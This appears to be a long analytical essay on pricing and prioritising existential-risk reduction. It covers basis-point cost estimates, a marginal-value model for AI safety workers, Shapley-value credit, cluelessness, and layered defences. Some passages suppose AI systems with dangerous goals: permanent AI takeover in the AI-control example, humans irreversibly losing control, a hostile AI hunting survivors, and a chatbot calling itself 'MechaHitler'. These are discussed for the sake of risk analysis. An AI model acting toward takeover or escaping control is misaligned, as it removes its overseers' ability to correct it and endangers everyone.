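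In 2023 the organisation also compared twelve invented projects, each costing $100 million, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. It counted only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, to see whether reducing existential risk would still be a priority if the far future were left out. A project with an expected reduction of 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, after allowing for failure, did about ten times as much good per dollar as the nets. In the most cautious case, a project that works removes between 0.5 and 5 basis points per $1 billion, but it has only a 20% chance of having any effect, and the effect may be harmful. The expected reduction is about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion, and $1,000 buys 13 years of healthy life, compared with 19 from nets.

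The result also depends on what the projects are compared with. Campaigns to free hens from cages did better than nine of the twelve projects when Rethink used its own estimates of how much hens can suffer and feel pleasure, but better than only two when it used much lower estimates.

### A fund with a target price

Linch (2022), in *.01% Fund*, proposed a fund based on this kind of estimate. It would seek projects that could lower existential risk by more than one basis point if everything went well, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Promising projects would get between $30,000 and $10 million to start, as long as their calculations made sense, they had no obvious flaws and they did not seem likely to do great harm. Larger funders could take over later.

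Linch wanted to give applicants a clear target, because the proposals Linch saw rarely had a clear explanation of how they would reduce risk and never included an estimate of the reduction. The target would also train grantmakers to judge such estimates. For example, a project that could remove 5% of a 3% existential risk could reduce total risk by 15 basis points.

An obvious worry was the optimiser's curse, a case of regressional Goodhart in which the highest estimate is probably too high. If a hundred projects are equally good and estimates of their effects typically err by a factor of three, the top-ranked project will look about fifteen times better than it is. Linch conceded that such a fund might back projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths", but expected grantmakers to improve with practice and later funders to be more sceptical. Linch also argued that people who rely on verbal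 arguments suffer from the same bias without noticing. That is true, but a number is easier than a verbal argument to quote without its caveats. One commenter recalled that the charity ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, had put off some funders with estimates of its own cost-effectiveness that they found exaggerated.

Another commenter asked how much risk existing projects had removed. Linch had no model for any of them, and said that most work so far had gone into research on priorities and building the movement, or into AI, where it was hard to tell what helped. Planned engineering projects, such as vaccine platforms and refuges, would be easier to estimate.

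A third objection was to measuring risk reduction in basis points. Because dangers overlap, eliminating a 1% risk removes 100 basis points of total risk if there are no other dangers, but only one if other dangers already make catastrophe 99% likely. In both cases, the chance of survival rises by about 1% of its previous level. Linch found the objection reasonable but kept basis points, partly because they were simpler.

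The fund never opened. In September 2022, about six months after publishing the proposal, Linch had no real plans to start it. Linch also called the price range off-the-cuff, saw more reasons to raise it than to lower it, and worried that others were basing large decisions on it.

### What one more AI safety worker adds

A simple model of AI safety careers measures the effect of one extra worker in microdooms. It assumes that each newcomer adds less than the one before, so that the total reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the workforce. If *n* people work in the field, *M* would be the ideal number, and *D* is the risk that the ideal workforce would remove, then

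risk removed by one more worker = *D* × ln((*n* + 1)/*n*) / ln *M*

The original calculation uses 350 workers, an ideal of 100,000 workers and a *D* of 20 percentage points. The formula gives 0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.0000496, or 49.6 microdooms, which matches the published figure of 49. This is about half a basis point, equivalent to saving about 400,000 people alive today.

The workforce has grown since then. In 2025, AI safety organisations employed roughly 600 people on technical work and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, counted as full-time posts. These numbers leave out many people who do relevant research at universities and elsewhere. Rerunning the formula shows which inputs matter:

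| Workers now | Ideal workforce | Risk at stake | Microdooms from one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 100,000 | 20 points | 50 |
| 600 (technical only) | 100,000 | 20 points | 29 |
| 1,100 | 100,000 | 20 points | 16 |
| 1,100 | 10,000 | 20 points | 20 |
| 1,100 | 10 million | 20 points | 11 |
| 1,100 | 100,000 | 2 points | 1.6 |

The estimate is directly proportional to the risk at stake, but making the ideal workforce a thousand times larger only just halves it. The current workforce was counted, while the ideal workforce, the risk at stake and the logarithmic curve are all guesses.

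The curve also implies that the first 350 workers had already removed 0.2 × ln 350 / ln 100,000, or about 10 percentage points of existential risk, which is five times Sempere's upper limit for the whole field. If we scale the curve down so that those workers removed two points, the next one removes 9.7 microdooms. If they removed a hundredth of a point, Sempere's lower limit, the next one removes 0.05. The model's author concluded that an extra professional averts at least one microdoom on any of the models, but that depends on assuming that the field as a whole removes a lot of risk.

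In one variant, growth from 350 to 10,000 workers removes ten percentage points of risk, and each new worker removes about ten microdooms regardless of how many came before. In the other, the existing 350 workers have together removed ten percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each, but the top tenth of workers account for 90% of the reduction. The published figure for the median worker is 31 microdooms, although the exact distribution for that split gives about 25. This variant covers only people already in the field, so it doesn't show how much risk another worker would remove.

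Such a model can still be useful for working backwards from a decision. A twenty-year career at $100,000 a year costs $2 million. It has to avert two microdooms to meet a price of $100 million per basis point, or 37 to meet Sempere's floor of $5.4 million. With 1,100 workers and 20 percentage points of risk at stake, the formula gives 16 microdooms, which meets the first price but not the second. With two percentage points at stake, it gives 1.6, which narrowly misses even the first. A funder can then argue about whether the field could remove two percentage points or twenty, which is easier to discuss than the effect of one person.

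On a logarithmic curve, growth from 350 to 1,100 workers cuts the value of adding one more by about two thirds, whatever the size of the risk. But the formula does not account for differences between workers. In 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in AI safety, while organisations still had trouble finding senior researchers and managers. A junior applicant who gets a job may take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good.

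### Shared credit

The value of that applicant depends on how we divide credit. Suppose an organisation creates a post worth 100 units, and three equally good people who would otherwise be idle apply for it. The one it hires has a counterfactual impact of zero, because either of the others would have done the job as well, while the organisation has a counterfactual impact of 100, because the post wouldn't exist without it.

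The opposite problem arises when every contributor is necessary. Suppose one organisation spends $40 million on a monitoring network and another spends $60 million on a vaccine plant. Together the two projects remove one basis point of risk, but neither removes any alone. Each organisation can correctly report that its project made a difference of one basis point, at a cost of $40 million for the network and $60 million for the plant. A donor who added up their reports would think that $100 million had bought two basis points. *Triple counting impact in EA* compares this to a problem at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when teams working on different diseases used inconsistent methods and counted some deaths two or three times.

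Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory that divides credit so that the shares always add up to the total. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. The network and the plant each add nothing if they join first and one basis point if they join second, so each gets half a basis point. In the hiring example, the organisation adds 100 units unless it joins before all three applicants, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so it gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33.

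The total cost of saving a life rises with the number of groups that must contribute. If four groups must each spend $5,000 to save a life, each can report a counterfactual cost of $5,000, but saving another life the same way would cost $20,000. Existential risk work often depends on researchers, advocates, officials and companies, so its counterfactual costs may look especially low compared with those of a charity that does most of the work itself.

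Sempere argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can achieve less together. Suppose twenty people could each do a separate project worth 10 units, for a total of 200, or all join one project worth 100 that fails if anyone drops out. Each person's counterfactual impact would be 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, so all twenty would join, and the total would be 100 units instead of 200. The Shapley value splits the joint project's 100 units equally, giving each person 5, so people who maximised their Shapley value would work separately.

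*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the ordinary measure. If three groups were each necessary for a $1 million donation, each had a counterfactual impact of $1 million, but it is a mistake to add the three figures. Their joint impact has to be worked out separately, by asking what would have happened if none of them had acted, and it is also $1 million. In the discussion, a defender of this view described a project worth $1 billion that needs one last contribution costing $2. Someone who claimed only a billionth of the credit would value their part at $1, refuse to pay, and lose the whole $1 billion.

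The defender is right about that decision, because everyone else has already contributed. If the others have not yet committed, the counterfactual comparison must include what they would do instead. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and a government that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on the nets spends it on something half as good. The charity's effect is then worth $1 million − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000 of nets. Likewise, if the project of twenty draws people away from better work, that loss counts against whoever persuaded them to join.

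The cost per basis point that a foundation should use therefore depends on the decision it is making. If the monitoring network already exists and will keep running, a foundation deciding whether to build the vaccine plant should use $60 million. If it has to pay for both, it should use $100 million, and it should also use that figure to estimate the cost of removing another basis point of risk in the same way.

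## Can we know whether an intervention lowers or raises the risk?

Anyone who gives a price per basis point of risk reduction, as Sempere does for AI safety research, assumes that the work lowers the risk. But some people who have spent years trying to make AI safer think their field may have raised it.

### Did early warnings speed up AI?

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By MIRI's account, its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky became one of the first people to warn that AI could end humanity, and MIRI later became the first organisation to work on alignment, the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI pursue the goals people intend. MIRI now wants companies to stop developing AI until somebody has solved that problem.

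Yudkowsky's ideas also drew people into building AI. Hagey reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. In a post reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was responding to a critic, so he may have been exaggerating.

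A participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thought that the public warnings had probably brought powerful AI closer but had also helped to create the field of alignment research. This participant had mixed feelings about the result and defended the warnings mainly on the grounds that people whose lives are in danger should hear about it. Yudkowsky also had influence apart from his warnings. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, reportedly learned of AGI from a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, before Yudkowsky had started to worry about it.

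A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* argued that market forces would have produced AGI sooner or later, so the choice was between AGI with a warning and AGI without one. This argument leaves out timing, which matters if safety researchers need more years than they will get. Others think the companies now in the lead are at least more careful than those that would otherwise have led.

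In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj gives more specific examples. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both feared advanced AI, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as an alignment technique, but it also turned models that only continued a text into useful assistants. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also pressed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer to train one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, which is some evidence that progress would have been slower without him, but henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

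### Can safety work make AI more dangerous?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could increase the danger even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

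1. AI will at some point fail badly, for instance by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Together, these premises imply that we should not make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

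An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that controlling a powerful system precisely is harder than doing damage with it. Others hope to limit the damage from a failure or to learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues think that damage is even harder to undo than to prevent, and that their reasoning would apply again to each later attempt.

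In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that it overlooks a pause in AI development, the measure many safety campaigners want most. A pause would stop the climber from going any higher. Cappelen and colleagues might not disagree, since they mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. They are mainly criticising safety work that allows development to continue.

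The argument depends on early failures preventing later ones, though failure need not be certain. In a simple model, AI development has three stages, with the same chance of failure *f* at each. A failure at either of the first two stages is a limited disaster, and a failure at the third is an existential catastrophe. If a limited disaster would make everyone stop AI development for good, the chance of an existential catastrophe is (1 − *f*)² × *f*. If nobody would stop, it is *f*.

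| Chance of failure at each stage | Existential risk if a disaster stops development | Existential risk if nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 33% | 14.8% | 33% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 10% |

A safety measure that cuts the failure rate from 50% to 33% raises existential risk slightly if a disaster would stop development, and lowers it a great deal if development would continue. A measure that cuts the rate to 10% lowers the risk in both cases. An organisation therefore has to predict how governments and companies would react to a disaster before it can know whether its work raises or lowers the risk.

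Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes a related argument that doesn't involve a disaster. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he points out that company leaders and officials understand some safety problems and are unlikely to allow a system's release until these seem solved, but they may overlook more obscure problems. Solving the problems they understand brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Dai concludes that such work may do more harm than good, and that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as valuable as solving it.

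One commenter doubted that leaders would wait for the obvious problems to be solved before releasing AI systems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders won't wait, solving the obvious problems makes the systems safer without hastening their release. Dai also reports Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve the obvious problems of today's models before they can solve the harder ones.

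Safety work could also encourage companies to use a risky system for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of losing control that year is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11%. If researchers halved the hazard, the probability for the year would fall to about 6%. But if the company then felt safe enough to run the system for three years instead of one, the total hazard would be 0.18 and the probability about 16%. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

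### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016, Greaves distinguished two ways of not knowing an action's total consequences. The first is simple cluelessness. Helping someone across the road might eventually lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past, and you have no reason to think either is more likely to. Because these unknown effects are symmetrical, they cancel out when you compare the two actions' expected value, and you can help for the ordinary reasons.

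In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that an action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than those of the alternative, some reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example was giving money for bed nets. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The early warnings about AI are similar. They attracted both safety researchers and people who wanted to build AI, and we have no reason to assume that the two effects were equally large.

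### When the evidence allows both signs

Consider a project that removes 10 basis points of existential risk if it works and otherwise backfires and adds 5. If it works with probability *p*, the expected reduction in basis points is

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

The project breaks even at *p* = 1/3. If the evidence allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6 and doesn't favour any single value of *p*, the expected reduction ranges from −2 basis points (an increase in risk) to +4.

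Some people would pick the value of *p* that seemed most reasonable to them. If they pick 0.4, the expected reduction is one basis point, so they would prefer the project to doing nothing. They know 0.4 is a rough guess, but they can't see what else they should act on.

Others think we should represent our beliefs by the whole range of probabilities that the evidence allows, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. On one common rule, an action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value for every probability in the range. By this rule, neither the project nor doing nothing is better than the other, so we should suspend judgement.

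Suspending judgement is different from thinking the two options are equally good. If they were equal, any small improvement to the project would make it the better choice. But adding a guaranteed reduction in risk of half a basis point moves the range to between −1.5 and +4.5, which still includes both negative and positive values, so we would still suspend judgement under the rule.

Critics object that the best guess is arbitrary. The midpoint of the range from 0.2 to 0.6 is 0.4. But we could also express the range as odds against success, from 4 to 1 down to 0.67 to 1. The midpoint of the odds is 2.33 to 1, a probability of 0.3, and with that value the project adds half a basis point of risk. Neither midpoint is better justified than the other. Defenders of best guesses can answer that nobody has to use a midpoint, and that someone who knows the project well may have good reasons for choosing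 0.4 that they cannot put into a formula.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that unawareness should lead us to suspend judgement about every choice, if we judge choices only by their total consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible consequences, or conceiving of them only vaguely. Someone rolling a die knows all six possible outcomes, but someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future could not have considered how their actions would affect the Industrial Revolution, because nobody had conceived of it.

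DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises and explains what follows if we reject each of them:

| Premise | What it claims | What may follow if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | To prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give it a higher expected value | If we may leave out the effects we cannot weigh, helping people in the near term probably comes first |
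| Conceptual | If our picture of the consequences is too vague, we have no basis for a precise expected value or even a best guess | We should make best guesses about all the consequences, however strange, and look for the actions that still come out best |
| Empirical | Our picture of the consequences is that vague for any two actions | Some actions, such as saving money until we know more, may be better without any arbitrary guesses, and we should take those |

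Rejecting the argument therefore doesn't automatically restore the usual case for reducing existential risk. DiGiovanni points out that even if we accept the argument, we could still be guided by compassion or by rules against dishonesty, because neither depends on adding up all the consequences.

To support the empirical premise, DiGiovanni considers research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have dangerous goals. He supposes that a project might lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by up to two percentage points, or raise it by up to one, for instance by making AI companies complacent. He says he made these numbers up, and that the evidence doesn't justify narrower ranges. The example illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it, since any range that includes both increases and decreases in risk will give the same verdict. Greaves and MacAskill,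 whom he quotes, think we can rule out much of the range. They don't believe that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

DiGiovanni gives two further reasons for keeping the ranges wide. First, the considerations we have thought of may be a biased sample. People may think mostly of reasons for acting or mostly of what could go wrong, depending on how cautious they are. Second, people who try to improve the far future have often found a new consideration that reversed their earlier conclusions. MIRI's founders, for example, wanted to speed AI up because they assumed that more intelligent beings would also be more moral, but they changed course in about 2003.

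He also separates two ways a project can go wrong. It might fail to change the outcome in the intended direction, or the intended outcome might not be better. Whether humanity's survival is good in expectation is part of the second problem. An organisation that aims only to lower the probability of catastrophe before 2100, without making one more likely later, can settle that question when it adopts the goal. It still has to know whether its projects lower the probability, but this is easier than foreseeing all their effects on the universe.

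### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics reply that we are also unaware of many possible consequences of everyday choices, such as whether to eat a sandwich. If unawareness prevents us from judging whether to work on AI safety, it seems that it should also prevent us from making these everyday judgments.

DiGiovanni answers that we understand quite well what sandwiches do to people and have a long record of eating them safely. His test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. For the sandwich, any reasonable way of filling them in gives the same answer. The critics respond that we cannot inspect what we are unaware of, so we cannot know that we are unaware of less in the sandwich case. The record of past sandwiches helps only if the next one will be similar. If we may assume that, we may also learn something, though less, from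 past attempts to reduce large dangers.

Both sides rely on past experience and disagree about how far they can generalise from it. But people have eaten billions of sandwiches and seen the results within hours, whereas nobody has ever confirmed that an AI safety project lowered existential risk.

The critics also argue that people can have good reasons without being able to state them. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But mathematicians eventually find many of the proofs, so they can learn how far to trust their intuitions. Someone with a strong feeling that a safety project will help humanity's long-term future gets no such feedback.

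DiGiovanni's argument can't plausibly cover every imaginable choice. If human extinction would be bad, we should obviously not press a button that is certain to cause it. It also seems clearly good to stop the leaders of all the nuclear powers if they are trying to kill everyone. Persuading the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is less clearly good, because it might distract officials from AI or make rival countries more suspicious. Somewhere between these cases, we stop having good reason to prefer one option and can only guess. DiGiovanni thinks that all the choices we actually face are past that point, and that we are probably clueless about them at present. Neither he nor his critics have shown exactly where the point is.

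### Do unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill has argued that an action's unexpected harms are balanced in expectation by the chance that it does more good than we expected, so we can rely on the effects we can estimate. A thought experiment supporting this view involves two hidden piles of objects. Alice, who made the piles, is right-handed, so she may have put more on the right. But she reads from left to right, so she may have started on the left. We have no idea which pile is heavier, and it seems reasonable to expect no difference on average.

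DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which effects outweigh the others is different from having reason to think that they cancel out. Discovering one consequence should also change our beliefs about undiscovered ones, and we are then unlikely to expect an exact balance. Robi Rahman, commenting on *Cluelessness*, called this great news, because we could correct our estimates in the direction that the discovery indicates. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions at once, and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be.

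The two sides also disagree about small pieces of evidence. Nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone gives their opinion some weight but, after considering everything else, has no idea whether a pause would raise or lower existential risk. If the number of signatures then rises to 40,000, that person should start to favour a pause if their other reasons cancelled out exactly. DiGiovanni finds such an exact balance implausible, while critics reply that the new signatures are evidence and should shift our view a little. If the critics are right, a trivial fact could determine how a foundation spends millions. They can answer that when two options are so nearly equal, the foundation loses little in expectation whichever it chooses.

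### Is the far future a special case?

Critics also reply that forecasting difficulty is a matter of degree. Dice are easy to predict, elections are harder and the far future is harder still. Superforecasters predict political events without knowing everything that could happen, and their precise probabilities are better than chance. The world of 2027 differs from the one in which they built their record up to 2025, yet we still expect that record to be some guide to 2027. The critics see no threshold beyond which such evidence becomes worthless.

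DiGiovanni accepts that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence of ability at long-term forecasting. But he thinks that superintelligent AI and space settlement may involve processes completely unlike those that superforecasters know. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament doesn't settle the matter, because accuracy on its short-term questions was unrelated to beliefs about extinction. Forecasting slightly better than chance also isn't always enough. In the example of the project that could backfire, a forecaster has to tell whether *p* is above or below one third.

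Grilo, in a comment on *Cluelessness*, rejects imprecise probabilities and recommends an argument against them by the philosopher Adam Elga. We can adapt it to existential risk by imagining two projects. The first lowers the risk by 10 basis points if a certain theory about AI is true and raises it by 5 if the theory is false. The second raises the risk by 5 basis points if the theory is true and lowers it by 10 if it is false. If the probability that the theory is true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected reduction from each project runs from −2 to +7 basis points. A foundation with imprecise probabilities could therefore reasonably turn down both, even though together they are certain to lower the risk by 5 basis points.

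The foundation can reply that it would accept both projects as a package, since the package is better than nothing whatever the probability. This works if it considers the projects together, but if they arrive a year apart, it has to make a plan in the first year and keep to it in the second. Similar arguments show that people who cannot compare their options may make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni answers that these arguments assume we should make each choice without regard to the rest of the sequence, an assumption he finds much less plausible than his normative premise.

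### Acting without knowing

An organisation has to do something with its money, even if that means leaving it in the bank. Some critics conclude that it must always be able to compare its options. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to choose one option over another.

Bracketing, which is one way to find such a reason, means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the basis of the rest. A charity can be fairly confident that bed nets prevent deaths among children now alive. If it has no idea how the nets will affect later generations, it can leave those effects out and still prefer buying nets to doing nothing. An organisation that works on existential risk could sometimes use bracketing too. If a network for detecting new viruses clearly makes people now alive safer, that is a reason to build it. Bracketing gives less support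 to AI safety research if we are also clueless about its effects on people now alive.

DiGiovanni objects that the verdict can depend on how we group the effects. For example, a dam might benefit a village by 2 units now but later shift a river, so that either the north gains 95 units and the south loses 100, or the reverse. We have no idea which. If we consider the two regions separately, we are clueless about each, so we set both aside and build the dam. If we consider them together, we know they will lose 5 units in total, which is more than the village gains, so we don't build it. Anyone who uses bracketing needs a reason to prefer one grouping to the other.

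Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) proposed that people who are clueless about long-term effects should rely on heuristics, simple rules that leave out much of the available information. A simple rule can do better than a detailed calculation because the calculation introduces errors. For example, if long-term effects are typically about 10 units in either direction, but estimates of them are typically wrong by 50, we will usually be closer to the truth if we ignore the effects.

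DiGiovanni answers that we need some reason to think a rule leads to better consequences overall. In this example, ignoring the long-term effects works only because we assumed we knew how large they typically are. Thorstad and Mogensen were also writing mainly about ordinary decisions. A rule that ignores the long term may be sensible for choosing a holiday but is much harder to justify for an organisation that exists to protect the long-term future.

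DiGiovanni thinks that even learning more before acting could backfire, because what we learn affects which projects we think of, and we might choose a worse one. Critics reply that the same is true of learning about anything, and that we don't usually treat it as a reason to stay ignorant.

An organisation can also change its projects so that their value depends less on the disputed probability. Suppose the project that could add 5 basis points of risk would do so only because its published results might help companies build dangerous systems. Sharing the results more selectively might reduce the possible harm to 2 basis points without losing any of the benefit. The expected reduction in risk would then be 12*p* − 2 basis points, which ranges from 0.4 to 5.2 for *p* between 0.2 and 0.6. People who use best guesses and people who use imprecise probabilities would both prefer this version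 to doing nothing, provided that the organisation had not overlooked another way it could backfire.

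## How should an organisation choose among interventions?

An organisation willing to act on estimates of how much risk its work removes may still have hundreds of possible projects. It can't estimate the effect of each one, so it usually starts by choosing which problems to work on.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders and career advisers compare problems on three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that they multiply into the good done by one more dollar:

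- Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources going to the problem.

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

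For example, suppose the risk from engineered pandemics is 3%, or 300 basis points, and funders spend $1 billion a year on reducing it. If doubling that sum would remove a tenth of the risk, the extra $1 billion would reduce it by 30 basis points, at about $33 million per basis point. If funders already spent $10 billion a year and doubling that would still remove only a tenth of the risk, each basis point would cost about $333 million.

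80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only if their total scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100. Some scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real differences are that large. The scores also depend on how the problems are defined. Malaria scores higher than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health, so a charity can raise its problem's score by defining the problem more narrowly.

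*Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives too much weight to neglectedness. The formula is true by definition but easy to misuse. If every $10 million removed one basis point of risk no matter how much others had spent, doubling a $1 billion field would remove ten times as much risk as doubling a $100 million field. The larger field's greater tractability would exactly cancel its lower neglectedness. Someone who assumed the two fields were equally tractable would wrongly conclude that the smaller one was ten times better. That assumption is right only if each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last, which 80,000 Hours thinks is the usual pattern.

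The formula also assumes that a little more money achieves a little more good. But a self-sufficient shelter that costs $100 million protects nobody when it is half built. If its builders have raised $60 million, another $20 million helps only by making it more likely that somebody will supply the last $20 million. A funder should therefore judge such a project as a whole and ask who else will pay for it.

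### Defence in depth

Projects can also make each other less valuable. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection that a danger has to get through before it kills everyone:

| Layer | What it does | Chance that it fails | Example for an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stops a catastrophe from starting | *c* | Safer laboratories |
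| Response | Stops the catastrophe from becoming global | *g* | Early detection and vaccines |
| Resilience | Keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction | *e* | Isolated shelters with stores of food |

Here *g* is the chance that the response fails if prevention has already failed, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails if both of the others have. The probability of extinction from this danger is then

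*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If each of the three layers has a 10% chance of failing, *p* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 10 basis points. Halving the chance of failure at any one layer reduces *p* to 5 basis points, and halving it at all three reduces *p* to 1.25.

The value of a project depends on which others go ahead. Whichever of the three improvements is made first removes 5 basis points of risk, the second removes 2.5 and the third 1.25. An organisation that evaluated them separately would credit each with 5, a total of 15, although there were only 10 to remove.

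Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funders should compare relative reductions, by asking which layer's chance of failure they can halve most cheaply. Cutting that chance by ten percentage points halves the risk of extinction if the chance starts at 20%, but removes only a tenth of the risk if it starts at 100%. For example, a large asteroid that hits Earth is almost certain to do global damage, so *g* is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

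The best way to divide a budget depends on its size, because each layer becomes harder to improve as people use up the cheap options. In an invented case, the first halving costs $10 million for prevention, $30 million for response and $50 million for resilience, and each further halving of the same layer costs twice as much as the last. The cheapest halvings then come in this order:

| Next halving | Cost | Total spent | Risk left, in basis points |
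|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $10 million | $10 million | 5 |
| Prevention again | $20 million | $30 million | 2.5 |
| Response | $30 million | $60 million | 1.25 |
| Prevention a third time | $40 million | $100 million | 0.63 |
| Resilience | $50 million | $150 million | 0.31 |

If the world can spend only $30 million, it should put it all into prevention, but with $150 million it should pay for all three layers. These totals are everyone's spending combined, so a small charity can put its whole budget into whichever layer other funders have neglected.

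The three layers are equally good at reducing extinction risk in this model, but they differ in their effect on smaller disasters. With a 10% chance of failure at each layer, the chance of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g*, or 1%. Better prevention or response can halve that chance, but better shelters leave it unchanged because they help only after the catastrophe has become global. An organisation that also cares about people alive today therefore has a reason to prefer the first two layers.

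The model leaves out how one layer affects another. Travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. Resilience may also be harder to improve for some dangers than for others. A hostile AI system could search for survivors and anticipate their plans, whereas a virus spreads only where people carry it. Beckstead has argued that even for pandemics, new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection.

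### Risk factors

A risk factor is an event or condition that weakens these defences, whether or not it could cause extinction by itself. Bad global governance is one example. A regional war is another, because countries at war are less likely to share data about a new virus or to agree on limits for dangerous research.

Small effects on several layers multiply. If a war raised the chance of failure at each layer from 10% to 15%, the risk of extinction would rise from 10 basis points to about 34. One catastrophe can also make the next one worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway at an airport crowded with flights diverted after a terrorist attack elsewhere. The congestion forced planes to taxi along the runway that others were using to take off.

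### Targeted and broad work

Targeted work, such as developing a vaccine, addresses one danger. Broad work, such as improving political institutions, is meant to help against many dangers at once. Suppose five independent dangers each carry a 10-basis-point risk of extinction. A targeted project that halves the chance of failure at one layer for one danger removes about 5 basis points. A political reform could remove as much by making each of the three layers only 3.5% less likely to fail against every danger, since 0.965³ is about 0.9, which cuts the total risk of 50 basis points by about a tenth.

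It is hard to show that a reform would have even this small effect. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for donors, argues that politicians neglect the long term because they lack information, have little motivation to help future people, and face elections every few years. It suggests giving future generations representatives in government, and mentions new bodies concerned with the future in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom. As evidence that institutions can have lasting effects, it cites Iceland's parliament, founded in 930, and research that links ancient states to higher incomes today.

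This evidence only weakly supports any particular reform. Many other institutions disappeared, so the parliament is a rare survivor, and even a lasting institution doesn't necessarily make catastrophes less likely. Founders Pledge itself says it is very hard to establish the value of broad improvements. It also warns that if one political party adopted the cause of future generations, the party's opponents might turn against the cause. It sees small, well-run countries as safer places to experiment, though their reforms matter much less if larger countries don't copy them.

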